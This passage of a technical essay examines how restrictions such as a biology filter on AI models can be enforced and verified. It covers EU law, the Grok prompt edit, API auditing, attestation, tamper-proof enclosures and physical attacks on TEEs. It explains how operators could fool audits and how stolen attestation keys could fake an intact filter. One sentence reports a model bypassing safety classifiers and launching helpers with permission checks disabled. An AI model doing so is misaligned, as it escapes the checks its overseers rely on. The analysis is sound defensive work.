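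Much therefore depends on whether the developer can separate the dangerous part from the rest of the machine, which it largely can for the appliance. The hospital could control the hardware, the network connection and its own data, and have the right to unlock the machine if it gave up the model, while a quorum controlled changes to the filter. The justification for that quorum weakens as open-weight models catch up, so the developer could have the lock open on a set date unless the quorum renews it. The developer could also deposit a signed unlocking release with the other key holders, for use if it goes out of business.

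Nvidia and supporters of off-switches disagree much more about limits on the chip itself. Their dispute is so hard to settle partly because the owner cannot give up the restricted part and keep the rest.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for most hardware and software sold in the EU. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. If a maker's risk assessment shows that the requirement is relevant, security updates must be able to fix the product's vulnerabilities. The maker must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter, and keep each security update available for at least ten years. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

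These requirements allow one-way fuses, such as a fused key hash or a version counter, as long as somebody can still sign repairs. A lock that nobody can change is much harder to justify, at least for software as complicated as the appliance's. A developer who lost the only signing key would be left with such a lock, so spare keys or a quorum would be a sensible legal and technical precaution.

*FAQs on the CRA*, a non-binding guide by European Commission staff, says that a maker may have to withdraw or recall a product if it has a flaw, particularly in hardware, that creates a very significant risk and that the maker cannot fix. Such cases are expected to be exceptional, and the guide does not require a patch for every flaw. Its example of a very low risk is a printer with an open debug port, which an attacker could reach only by breaking a tamper-evident seal, taking the printer apart and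 soldering wires to its circuit board.

That judgement is sensible for a printer, because its owner wants it to be secure. But the appliance's owner may be the attacker, and might be willing to spend an afternoon soldering to get the unfiltered model. A developer could therefore comply with the act and still have a weak capability lock.

The act is mainly designed to protect users from other people. It requires makers to protect programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user", which is hard to apply to a developer that tightens the biology filter against the hospital's wishes. The hospital's contract might count as authorisation, but the duty does not apply yet, so courts have not had to decide.

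The European Union also gives users some power to decline updates. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, makers must let users postpone them or opt out. Makers do not have to provide automatic updates for professional networks whose users would not expect them. They must also deliver security updates separately from updates that change a product's functions, where this is technically feasible. The hospital should then be able to fix a bug in the network software without accepting a longer list of blocked subjects. An update that stops researchers from tricking the filter is harder to classify, because it restricts the hospital's own staff instead of protecting them.

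The act's reporting duties are already in force, as of 11 September 2026. Makers must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe security incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The act's example of such an incident is an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel that delivers security updates. A developer would presumably have to report it if a thief did this with the developer's stolen signing key.

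The act also encourages makers to consider releasing a product's source code when support ends, either to the public or to a company that will continue the repairs. The source code alone would not be enough for a locked appliance, which would not run anything the new company compiled. The developer would also have to transfer its signing key, sign the new company's releases, or let the hospital install its own key, as Pixel owners can.

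The appliance is clearly a product under the act. The act probably covers the developer's key server too, because its definition of a product includes remote processing that the maker designed and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. Standalone cloud services are generally subject to other EU rules instead, so the hospital could not rely on the act's update requirements if it rented the model through a browser.

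## Cloud-hosted models: checking the operator

A hospital that rents the model through a browser never handles the weights, the biology filter or the machine that runs them. To get around the filter, the hospital's researchers would have to break into the operator's systems or find wording that the filter misses. The cloud service therefore protects a restriction against its own users better than the appliance can.

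The operator has the weights, the filter, the hardware and the signing keys, so its engineers can secretly change the filter for every customer or just one. To guard against this, the hospital can rely on the operator's published promises, test the service from outside, or insist on a service that attests to the software it is running.

### One set of weights, two products

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so they show how much of a restriction can lie outside the model. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1, the general version, has two cybersecurity checks. A probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model trained to classify such conversations. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange. If it does, Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces.

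Whether these checks apply depends on the customer's account. Anthropic relaxes the biology safeguards for people and organisations it has vetted, and plans to do the same for cybersecurity. It also adjusts the checks over time. For example, Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch. Anthropic announced that change, but a customer could not directly see an unannounced one.

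Some restrictions also protect the operator's business. Axios reported that Fable 5 reroutes certain requests about model distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

Other restrictions are just text in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. On Anthropic's own website, safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. *AISPA* (2026) points out that users cannot see the system prompt, and that it can turn even a well-behaved model against their interests. The operator can change it by editing the text, without any training or new hardware.

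### The change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025 someone made such an edit to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, and that this violated the company's policies.

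xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made the edit got around it, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. The company announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts on the website GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

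Publishing the prompts lets outsiders comment on each change, but nothing on GitHub proves that the running chatbot uses the published text. An employee who bypassed review again could change the live prompt without updating the public copy. The extra checks may well make this harder, but outsiders have to trust xAI's account of them. The monitoring team depends on somebody recognising a bad answer, which was easy in May because Grok's answers were so bizarre. A prompt that made Grok slightly more willing to discuss toxins could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

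xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder (2025). Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached Grok's users on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

A published prompt is still better than a secret one, because a customer who catches the service contradicting it has evidence to show a regulator. Some operators will refuse to publish, partly because a public prompt helps people who want to get around it. *AISPA* therefore proposes that independent auditors read system prompts in confidence. Like GitHub's readers, the auditors would need evidence that the prompt they read is the one in use.

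### Testing from outside

Most researchers who test hosted models are looking for a different deception, in which a seller charges for an expensive model but runs a cheaper one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study of "shadow APIs", which are unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers and tested three in depth. Of 24 model endpoints (addresses where programs send requests for a particular model), 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical questions correctly when accessed through Google, but only about 37% through the resellers. Scores for harmful answers were sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high, so anyone who runs a safety test through a reseller may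 be testing a different model.

Small substitutions are much harder to catch than these. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish models from quantized copies, which store each weight with fewer bits and are cheaper to run.

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training a classifier to recognise each version's style | 10,000 training answers and 1,000 test answers per version | About 50% accurate, no better than guessing |
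| Asking the model what it is | 500 queries per model | It may name its family and maker, but not reliably its size or compression |
| Comparing scores on a general-knowledge test | Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters | 78.2% for the original and 77.8% for the copy |
| Comparing the distribution of answers statistically | 25 prompts, in 100 simulated audits | Caught the copy less than 20% of the time for smaller models |

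The statistical test worked better on a larger model, but an operator can defeat it by using the quantized copy for only some of the answers. When 20% of the answers came from that copy, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest service. An operator can also recognise a well-known test and send its questions to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to prevent this by avoiding recognisable patterns of queries, but it needs an authentic copy of the model for comparison, which the hospital could not get for a closed model.

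Later tests detect whole substitutions cheaply. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a service to make trivial choices, such as picking a number or a colour. Models have different habits in such choices, so 50 answers to each of five questions give a kind of fingerprint. For each question *j*, a standard test gives a value *p*ⱼ, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two services behaved identically. The method combines the *J* values as

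*T* = (1 ÷ *J*) × Σ tan[π(½ − *p*ⱼ)]

and converts the result back into a single probability, *p* = ½ − arctan(*T*) ÷ π. Suppose four questions show nothing unusual (*p* = 0.5) and one shows a striking difference (*p* = 0.001). Averaging the five values would give 0.4 and hide the difference. The formula gives *T* ≈ 64 and a combined *p* of about 0.005, so one revealing question is enough.

Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, the audit was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. False alarms have little effect on that average because 15 of the 16 cases for each model were substitutions, so an audit that flagged everything would have scored 94%. At the threshold they used, an honest service should fail about one audit in 20, so a hospital that ran one every day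 would get roughly 18 false alarms a year.

The comparison also needs a service that the auditor already trusts, normally the developer's own. It can therefore catch a dishonest reseller, but not a developer that changes the model on its official service. To detect such a change, a customer has to compare the service's current behaviour with its past behaviour.

Chauvin and colleagues do this by sending a single letter, "x", and requesting one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. They repeat the request ten times, average each token's log probability, and compare the averages with earlier ones. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. Testing a service every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices. They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found frequent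 signs of change. One provider, Fireworks, had nine likely changes across 14 endpoints, a rate of about two per endpoint per year.

Operators can block this method by withholding the probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through one large gateway supplied them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the tokens, and reports running it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. But neither method shows whether a detected change comes from a new model, a new system prompt or just a different graphics card.

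### Testing the restriction itself

A test of the model's identity may not detect a change to its restrictions. The biology filter blocks only dangerous exchanges, so the operator could loosen it or switch it off completely and still pass tests that check the model's reply to "x" or its choice of a colour.

Detecting changes to the system prompt is more complicated. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and altered its instructions or settings in 26 ways. Some minor changes caused frequent alarms, while some that they classed as large caused none for Claude Sonnet 5.5 or DeepSeek Flash. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed the test in *AgentProv* to be insensitive to such changes. It offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and records which it picks. The test caught all 630 model substitutions that they tried. When they added a system prompt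 but kept the right model, it raised an alarm in only 7% of cases, compared with 67% and 53% for two older methods. This makes it clearly better for avoiding false accusations against honest resellers, but a test with this aim is likely to miss an edit like the one to Grok, which leaves the model's identity unchanged.

The hospital would do better to test the filter directly. It could write 50 harmless questions that the filter normally blocks and send them every night. If the operator loosened the filter so that each question had a 10% chance of getting through, the chance that all 50 would still be blocked would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. The hospital could also test Anthropic's rerouting. Anthropic reports that its classifiers fired consistently across the cybersecurity evaluations it ran, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. If Fable 5.1 began to do much better than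 Opus 4.8 on similar tasks, the rerouting would probably be off.

These tests are worth running because they are inexpensive and need no help from the operator. They work best against changes that affect every customer, such as a mistake in an update. An operator that wanted to cheat could recognise the nightly questions and keep blocking them. It could also remove the filter for another customer, whose answers the hospital would never see.

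### What Apple's servers prove to a phone

Cai and colleagues conclude that trusted execution environments offer the most robust protection against hidden model substitutions, if operators adopt them. In their test on one H100, the protection reduced throughput by 15% with one request at a time and by 3% with 64 at once.

The best-known service of this kind is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to process itself. It uses Apple's own chips instead of Nvidia's. In the design that Apple published in 2024, a request goes through these steps:

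1. The phone receives public keys and signed attestations from a group of servers.
2. It checks that Apple has certified each server and that the server's measurements match a release in a public transparency log.
3. It encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it.
4. It sends the request through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
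5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

Administrators cannot log in to the servers remotely to look at a request, and the servers can send out only predefined kinds of log entry. Apple promised to publish every production release for inspection within 90 days of logging it. It also lets researchers run the software on a Mac with demonstration models, and offers up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws.

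These measures are meant to protect users' data from Apple, but they also give some protection against secret changes to restrictions. If the biology filter were part of the measured software, Apple could still change or remove it, but only by adding an entry to the public log, because phones would refuse to send requests to an unlogged release. Researchers could compare the two releases, although they might have to wait up to three months to see the new one.

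Apple also designs the chips, signs the software, runs the log and writes the iPhone program that does the checking, so an iPhone owner relies on Apple for nearly every part of the check. Outside researchers reduce that dependence by examining the releases.

### Google's and Anthropic's versions

Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, and the user's device checks an attestation before it sends data through an encrypted connection. Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the design. NCC found some weaknesses, including a timing clue that might in some conditions link a request to a user. It concluded that Google had done a good deal to limit the exposure of user data, except in the case where Google as a whole organisation decided to expose it. Such a system protects customers much better from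 a curious engineer or an intruder than from a decision by the company's management.

In 2025, Anthropic published research on confidential inference with the security company Pattern Labs. The work described a design, not a service that customers could check. The design would keep both the user's data and the model's weights encrypted until they reach a protected environment running approved software. Protecting the weights also makes it harder for a thief to run the model without its guardrails.

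All three designs aim to keep users' data private, and none was designed to show customers which subjects the model refuses. Apple's design reveals the most about restrictions because it has a public log. To give customers direct evidence, an operator would have to add something like the attested guardrails that Jin and colleagues built, and also include the system prompt in the measurement.

Even then, the evidence would cover only the server that answered. A regulator checking that nobody was getting unfiltered answers would also need a list of every machine with a copy of the weights.

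### Why operators want a free hand

Operators have good reasons to change a hosted model quickly. If someone discovers a phrase that gets past the biology filter, the operator can fix the filter for all customers within hours, whereas the owner of an appliance may postpone the update for months. An operator can also withdraw a faulty model. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering.

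An operator can also look for rare problems across many customers. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally starting helper programs with those checks disabled. Anthropic reports that these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Even at one case in 10,000, a hospital making 1,000 requests a month would encounter one about every ten months, and might not recognise it.

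Attestation makes some of this slower. The operator has to build a new release, log it and restart the servers with it, rather than edit the filter on a running server. Any further delay depends on which releases the hospital's verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts every logged release that the operator has signed, an urgent fix can go out the same day, but so can a weaker filter, and the hospital will learn of it only if somebody reads the log. If the verifier accepts only releases that the hospital or its auditor has approved, the operator cannot weaken the filter on the hospital's service without that approval. But urgent fixes need approval too, and until they get it, the hospital must either do without the service or use the version with the flaw.

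I would not count the withdrawal of a faulty model as a cost of attestation, because an operator can always switch its servers off.

Monitoring is harder to reconcile with Apple-style attestation. If the operator cannot read requests, it cannot notice that one person has split a dangerous project into 40 innocent-looking questions across several accounts. A developer could run the monitor inside the TEE and let it send out only a warning when it finds something suspicious. Customers would then have to check what else the monitor was allowed to report, and a warning without the conversation would give the operator's investigators little evidence.

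Finally, the servers are in the operator's building, where its staff can open a machine, attach equipment and take as long as they like. TEE makers generally don't promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Apple tries to guard against tampering before a server enters service. It photographs the components at high resolution, seals the machine, arms a switch that detects opening, and has an outside observer monitor further checks when the server reaches the data centre. These precautions make it harder for a supplier or a small group of employees to tamper with a server unnoticed, but iPhone owners cannot inspect the servers themselves.

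## Local hardware and physical tampering

With the appliance, the hospital has the machine and the developer has to trust the hospital, which is the reverse of the cloud service. If the biology filter is partly meant to restrict the hospital's own staff, those staff can tamper with the hardware for as long as they like.

Today's TEEs do not cover this case. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE for virtual machines, says users must still trust AMD's silicon, firmware and handling of keys. They must also trust whoever physically hosts the running machine (for the appliance, the hospital) not to attack the hardware.

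An owner can practise tampering more easily than a burglar can. A determined hospital could buy a second appliance and ruin it while learning, and nobody outside would know about the failures. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft on checking treaties between rival states, Cankaya expects attackers to practise on replicas and use only methods that have worked reliably. The tools are also getting cheaper. O'Gara and colleagues mention electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them.

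### Two kinds of owner

An honest hospital has its own reasons to worry about tampering, since someone could have altered the appliance during delivery or a contractor could open it overnight. It will record the seal numbers, let inspectors in and report anything odd, so the appliance only has to make tampering visible.

A hospital that wants to remove the filter controls the door, the cameras and the visitors' log, and it won't report itself. Evidence of tampering matters to such an owner only if an outsider examines the machine and can impose a penalty the owner cares about. Otherwise, the appliance must either withstand the attack or destroy what the owner wants before the owner reaches it.

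If a hospital's management wants the filter but a single administrator does not, the management can act as the inspector, and a seal and a locked door may be enough.

### Seals, meshes and enclosures that make keys

A seal over the appliance's screws can show that someone has opened the case, unless the intruder can lift the seal or replace it with a copy. Petrie and Aarne note that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed. They suggest adding round-the-clock cameras, which data centres usually already have. The cameras in the hospital's server room would have to send their footage to someone outside the hospital.

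A sensor mesh is a fine pattern of conducting tracks inside the enclosure's walls. A circuit continually measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, and drilling through a track changes the reading. Another design sends radio waves around the inside of the enclosure and measures their reflections, which an inserted tool would change. Researchers have tested one prototype only with metal probes, so it is unclear how well it would detect plastic probes.

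These sensors have to keep working when the machine is unplugged, or the owner could cut the power before drilling. They therefore need battery power from the factory onwards.

A key-generating enclosure protects secrets without a battery while the machine is off. Small manufacturing differences give each enclosure's mesh slightly different electrical properties. At start-up, a circuit measures these properties and computes from them the key that decrypts the device's secrets. Nothing stores the key while the power is off. If someone has drilled through the wall, the measurements are different, the circuit computes the wrong key, and the secrets stay encrypted. Engineers call a component that produces a key this way a physically unclonable function, or PUF. The memory pattern in Clifford and colleagues' hard lock is another PUF, but it only identifies a chip and would not reveal a hole in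 the box around it.

Deriving the key may take seconds, but some attacks require a response within milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues therefore describe an enclosure whose circuit first derives the key, then monitors the mesh and deletes the key and any decrypted data if the reading changes.

Petrie and Aarne point out a weakness in using such a key to protect something every device shares. If the key protects a chip's firmware, an attacker who gets one unencrypted copy, perhaps from a disloyal employee of the chip maker, can use it on every chip. The appliance's weights have the same problem, because every hospital receives the same model.

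| Defence | What it detects | When it detects it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal | An opened case | At the next inspection | An intruder may replace the seal |
| Mesh with a battery | A cut or drilled wall | At once | It stops working if the battery fails |
| Key-generating enclosure | A damaged wall, even if the power was off | At the next start-up, or at once if it also monitors the mesh | The key is in the circuitry while the machine runs |
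| Sensors for light, voltage, radiation and temperature | Attempts to disturb or read the chip | At once | Ordinary faults can set them off |

A device's response to a break-in should depend on what the owner hopes to gain. Erasing the keys is enough to protect encrypted weights, but an owner who wants unrestricted computing power may not care about the keys, so a device that enforces a cap on computation has to ruin the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest capacitors that send a destructive voltage through the chip, which a maker could add to existing boards. A more experimental option is nanothermite, a layer of reactive particles that burns the chip's surface when a small current ignites it.

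Someone also has to learn that the device has responded to tampering. Petrie and Aarne propose that every device regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that inspectors investigate any device whose signal stops.

### The levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, the devices or programs that store keys and use them to encrypt and sign. Its four levels set increasingly strict requirements for physical protection.

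| Level | Physical protection of a hardware module |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components, with no need to detect tampering |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and circuits that erase secrets when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection of a break-in from any direction, with erasure, plus protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages and against deliberately induced faults |

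Level 2 would suit the honest hospital. The developer would want Level 4 against a hostile one, which could cut through the side of the box to avoid opening its cover.

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices rated Level 4, the top rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Both companies publish little about their defences, which makes the devices harder to attack but also harder for outsiders to assess.

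A certificate covers only the module inside a stated boundary. The appliance could contain a Level 4 module that protects the weights' decryption key but then sends it to an unprotected processor, which decrypts the weights into memory. The developer would need to include the processor, memory and AI chips in the boundary too. O'Gara and colleagues warn that most research on tamper protection concerns low-power devices such as smart cards. They suggest extending Levels 3 and 4 with requirements for high-performance chips and for side-channel attacks.

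### False alarms, heat and repairs

Suppose each enclosure gives a false alarm once in ten years on average. A hospital that kept one appliance for three years would have about a one in four chance of seeing a false alarm. A data centre with 10,000 enclosures would see about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day.

If the appliance only erases its keys, the encrypted weights remain on the disk, and the developer can send a new key after an inspector has visited. If it burns its chips, the hospital needs a new appliance. A designer could set two thresholds, so that a small change in the mesh pauses the machine and a clear break erases the keys. This would prevent some accidental erasures, but it would also let an owner experiment patiently just below the second threshold.

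Heat makes enclosures for AI chips difficult to build. One Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, and a tightly closed box would trap that heat. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a probe. Alternatively, liquid could circulate inside the enclosure and pass its heat through the wall to a separate cooling system.

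Repairs are awkward because the safest enclosure is one that nobody reopens. Suppose the appliance has eight AI chips, each with a 5% chance of failing in any year. The chance that all eight still work after three years is 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29. If the developer installs ten chips and the appliance needs only eight, the chance of having enough rises to about 0.84. The spare chips help only if the software and the connections between chips keep working when a chip fails.

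The alternative is to enclose each chip separately, so that technicians can replace one without opening the others. An attacker who defeats one enclosure then gets only one chip. But the chips have to encrypt everything they send one another, and the maker has to fit an enclosure and its cooling around every chip. A large box around the whole server would be quicker to develop.

### Attacks on the processors' own protection

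Most AI servers have no such enclosure, so an owner who opens the case can reach the memory and the processor directly. In 2025 researchers disclosed three inexpensive attacks that someone with this access could use to defeat the TEEs of Intel and AMD. The attacks affected Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program, as well as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Guarantee lost |
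|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical access to the server | At most about $1,000 | Secrecy of data in SGX, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Secrecy and integrity of SGX's protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of data in SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, including Intel attestation keys |

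The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with colleagues in Birmingham. The $1,000 figure for WireTap is the top of the $50 to $1,000 range that Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) gives for the two attacks together. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment such attacks need, and say that a hobbyist could now build their setup from second-hand parts. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) includes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. If that is right, a visiting technician might have enough time to carry it out, at least with an accomplice who controlled the operating system.

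Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised their TEEs would stop physical attacks of this kind. Intel declined to issue a CVE, the usual public identifier for a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It said that an optional memory-protection mode on newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel maintained its position on the third attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD plans no fix for that attack, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It gave a similar answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, about a physical attack that several of the Battering RAM researchers had helped to report.

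The companies could not easily have fixed the cause anyway. The weakness behind TEE.fail and Battering RAM is in the circuits that encrypt memory, so *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that removing it requires changes to the hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update could not remove it on current processors. When software can help, a vendor may release a fix even though it has not promised one. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates for a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the chip's security processor (AMD, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

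The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer of a well-guarded data centre. It is of almost no use to the appliance's developer, because the vendors' promise does not cover the hospital's server room. An enclosure around the processor and its memory would help, since these attacks require getting inside the case.

Some keys can also be stolen without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors.

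### What a stolen attestation key can do

Someone who steals an attestation key can sign false reports that a verifier cannot distinguish from real ones. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with keys from Intel machines whose official status was up to date. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the check while running GPU workloads without TEE protection.

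In the toy example, a hospital with a stolen key could load the weakened filter and still report the approved value of 748. Every check would succeed, so the developer's server would send the decryption key for the weights. The hospital could then decrypt the weights on a machine with no filter.

If the developer has recorded the appliance's public key, the hospital cannot use a key taken from another server. But the hospital also has the appliance itself and can attack it.

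Stolen keys are a problem for data centres too, because an ordinary report does not show where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes a malicious operator who produces valid attestations while secretly running the work on hardware it can physically access. A customer who believes the service runs in a guarded building could receive valid reports from a server in somebody's garage. Chuang and colleagues found deployed services, especially blockchain services, that adopt TEEs so that users need not trust the operator, even though the chip makers rely on the operator for physical security.

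The proposed remedies all add evidence about where the machine is kept. *Proof of Cloud* matches the TEE's report with a second report, signed by the cloud provider, showing that the machine is in the provider's data centre. In *TEE Anchor*, the organisation that hosts a machine endorses it. Chuang and colleagues mention the stricter option of sending secrets only to listed processors known to be in secure places. Intel says that anyone relying on a platform should understand how its owner protects it physically.

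These remedies suit a hospital that rents a model, provided the company guarding the building is independent of the company running the model. For the appliance, they would require an outside guard in the hospital's server room.

### Inspecting a sample

If nobody can guard every machine, inspectors can examine a random sample. Suppose the owners of 10,000 devices have altered 100 of them, and inspectors open 300. If an inspection never misses an alteration, the chance of finding at least one is

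1 − C(9,900, 300) ÷ C(10,000, 300) ≈ 0.95

This is the same calculation as for AttestLLM's randomly chosen layers. The result depends heavily on how many devices the owners have altered.

| Altered devices | Chance that 300 inspections find at least one | The same, if each inspection misses half of alterations | Chance after 12 monthly rounds, if inspections miss nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% | 31% |
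| 10 | 26% | 14% | 97% |
| 100 | 95% | 78% | Over 99.9% |

Inspectors have a 3% chance of finding a single altered device in one round. To raise that to 95%, they would have to open 9,500 of the 10,000 devices. Monthly rounds help only if the device stays altered and the owner cannot predict which devices the inspectors will choose.

Inspections also produce false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 devices are altered and an inspection wrongly flags 1% of intact ones, a sample of 300 will include about three altered devices and about three intact ones that are wrongly flagged. An owner who has cheated can then claim all six are false alarms.

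One device escaping a cap on training matters little, because removing the cap from one chip in 10,000 frees only 0.01% of the computing power. But for the biology filter, one opened appliance is enough to do harm.

### Is tamper evidence enough for a treaty?

The arithmetic supports Ansari's argument for tamper evidence when the limit is on large training runs. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second performs about 1.3 × 10²² in a year, so a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 8,000 altered chips running for a year. If 8,000 of 10,000 chips were altered, inspecting two at random would give a 96% chance of finding one. The 100 altered chips in the earlier example would take about 80 years to finish the same run.

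The threat of discovery also has to deter the cheater. Cankaya uses a rule from research on covert adversaries, in which cheating does not pay if

*q* × *C* > *G*

where *q* is the chance of being caught, *C* is the cost of being caught, and *G* is the gain from cheating. With *q* = 0.95, the penalty has to be only slightly larger than the gain. With *q* = 0.03, it has to be more than 33 times as large.

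A state that has decided to leave the treaty no longer cares about *q*. It can expel the inspectors, break every seal in a weekend and keep using the chips, unless the enclosures disable them, as in FlexHEG.

Even a state that wants to stay in the treaty may dispute what the inspectors find, because a faulty sensor or a stray bit flip can look like cheating. The threat is empty if the other side excuses every anomaly, but the treaty will soon collapse if it treats them all as violations. Cankaya proposes learning the typical false alarms in advance and agreeing on increasingly intrusive investigations, which must end by attributing the anomaly to error or malice.

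The cost of defeating an enclosure without leaving a trace is also unclear. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably compromise the best current enclosures, but cannot estimate the cost per additional device. Altering 8,000 devices at $1 million each would cost $8 billion, which might deter even a large state, but at $1,000 each it would cost $8 million, and the seals would provide little protection by themselves. Cankaya therefore does not rely on seals or PUFs alone, and wants continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and which devices they touch.

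Tamper evidence is probably adequate for a limit on large training runs if inspectors have regular access, somebody watches the buildings, and the parties want the treaty to survive. It is a poor basis for a ban on particular uses of a model, and Cankaya considers violations of such a ban the hardest to catch. Nuclear inspectors try to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium, and the equivalent for a model's weights is one copy.

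### The two machines compared

The comparison below assumes that both machines use attestation and that the appliance has a tamper-responsive enclosure.

| | Cloud service | Local appliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the hardware | The operator, or the data centre it rents from | The hospital |
| Who can loosen the restriction | The operator, and anyone who steals enough signing keys | The holders of the signing keys, and the hospital if it defeats the hardware |
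| Who can notice | The hospital, through attestation and its own tests, and outsiders if there is a public log | The developer, through attestation, and an inspector who visits |
| What must be trusted | The chip maker, the approved software, and whoever guards the data centre | The chip maker, the approved software, and the enclosure or the hospital |
| Speed of repair | Often hours for software | Days to months for software, depending on when the hospital installs the update, and a new machine for some hardware flaws |
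| Effect of one breach | A weakened filter can affect every customer until the operator restores it, and stolen weights are beyond recall | One machine loses its filter, but if the hospital extracts the weights, copies can spread beyond recall |
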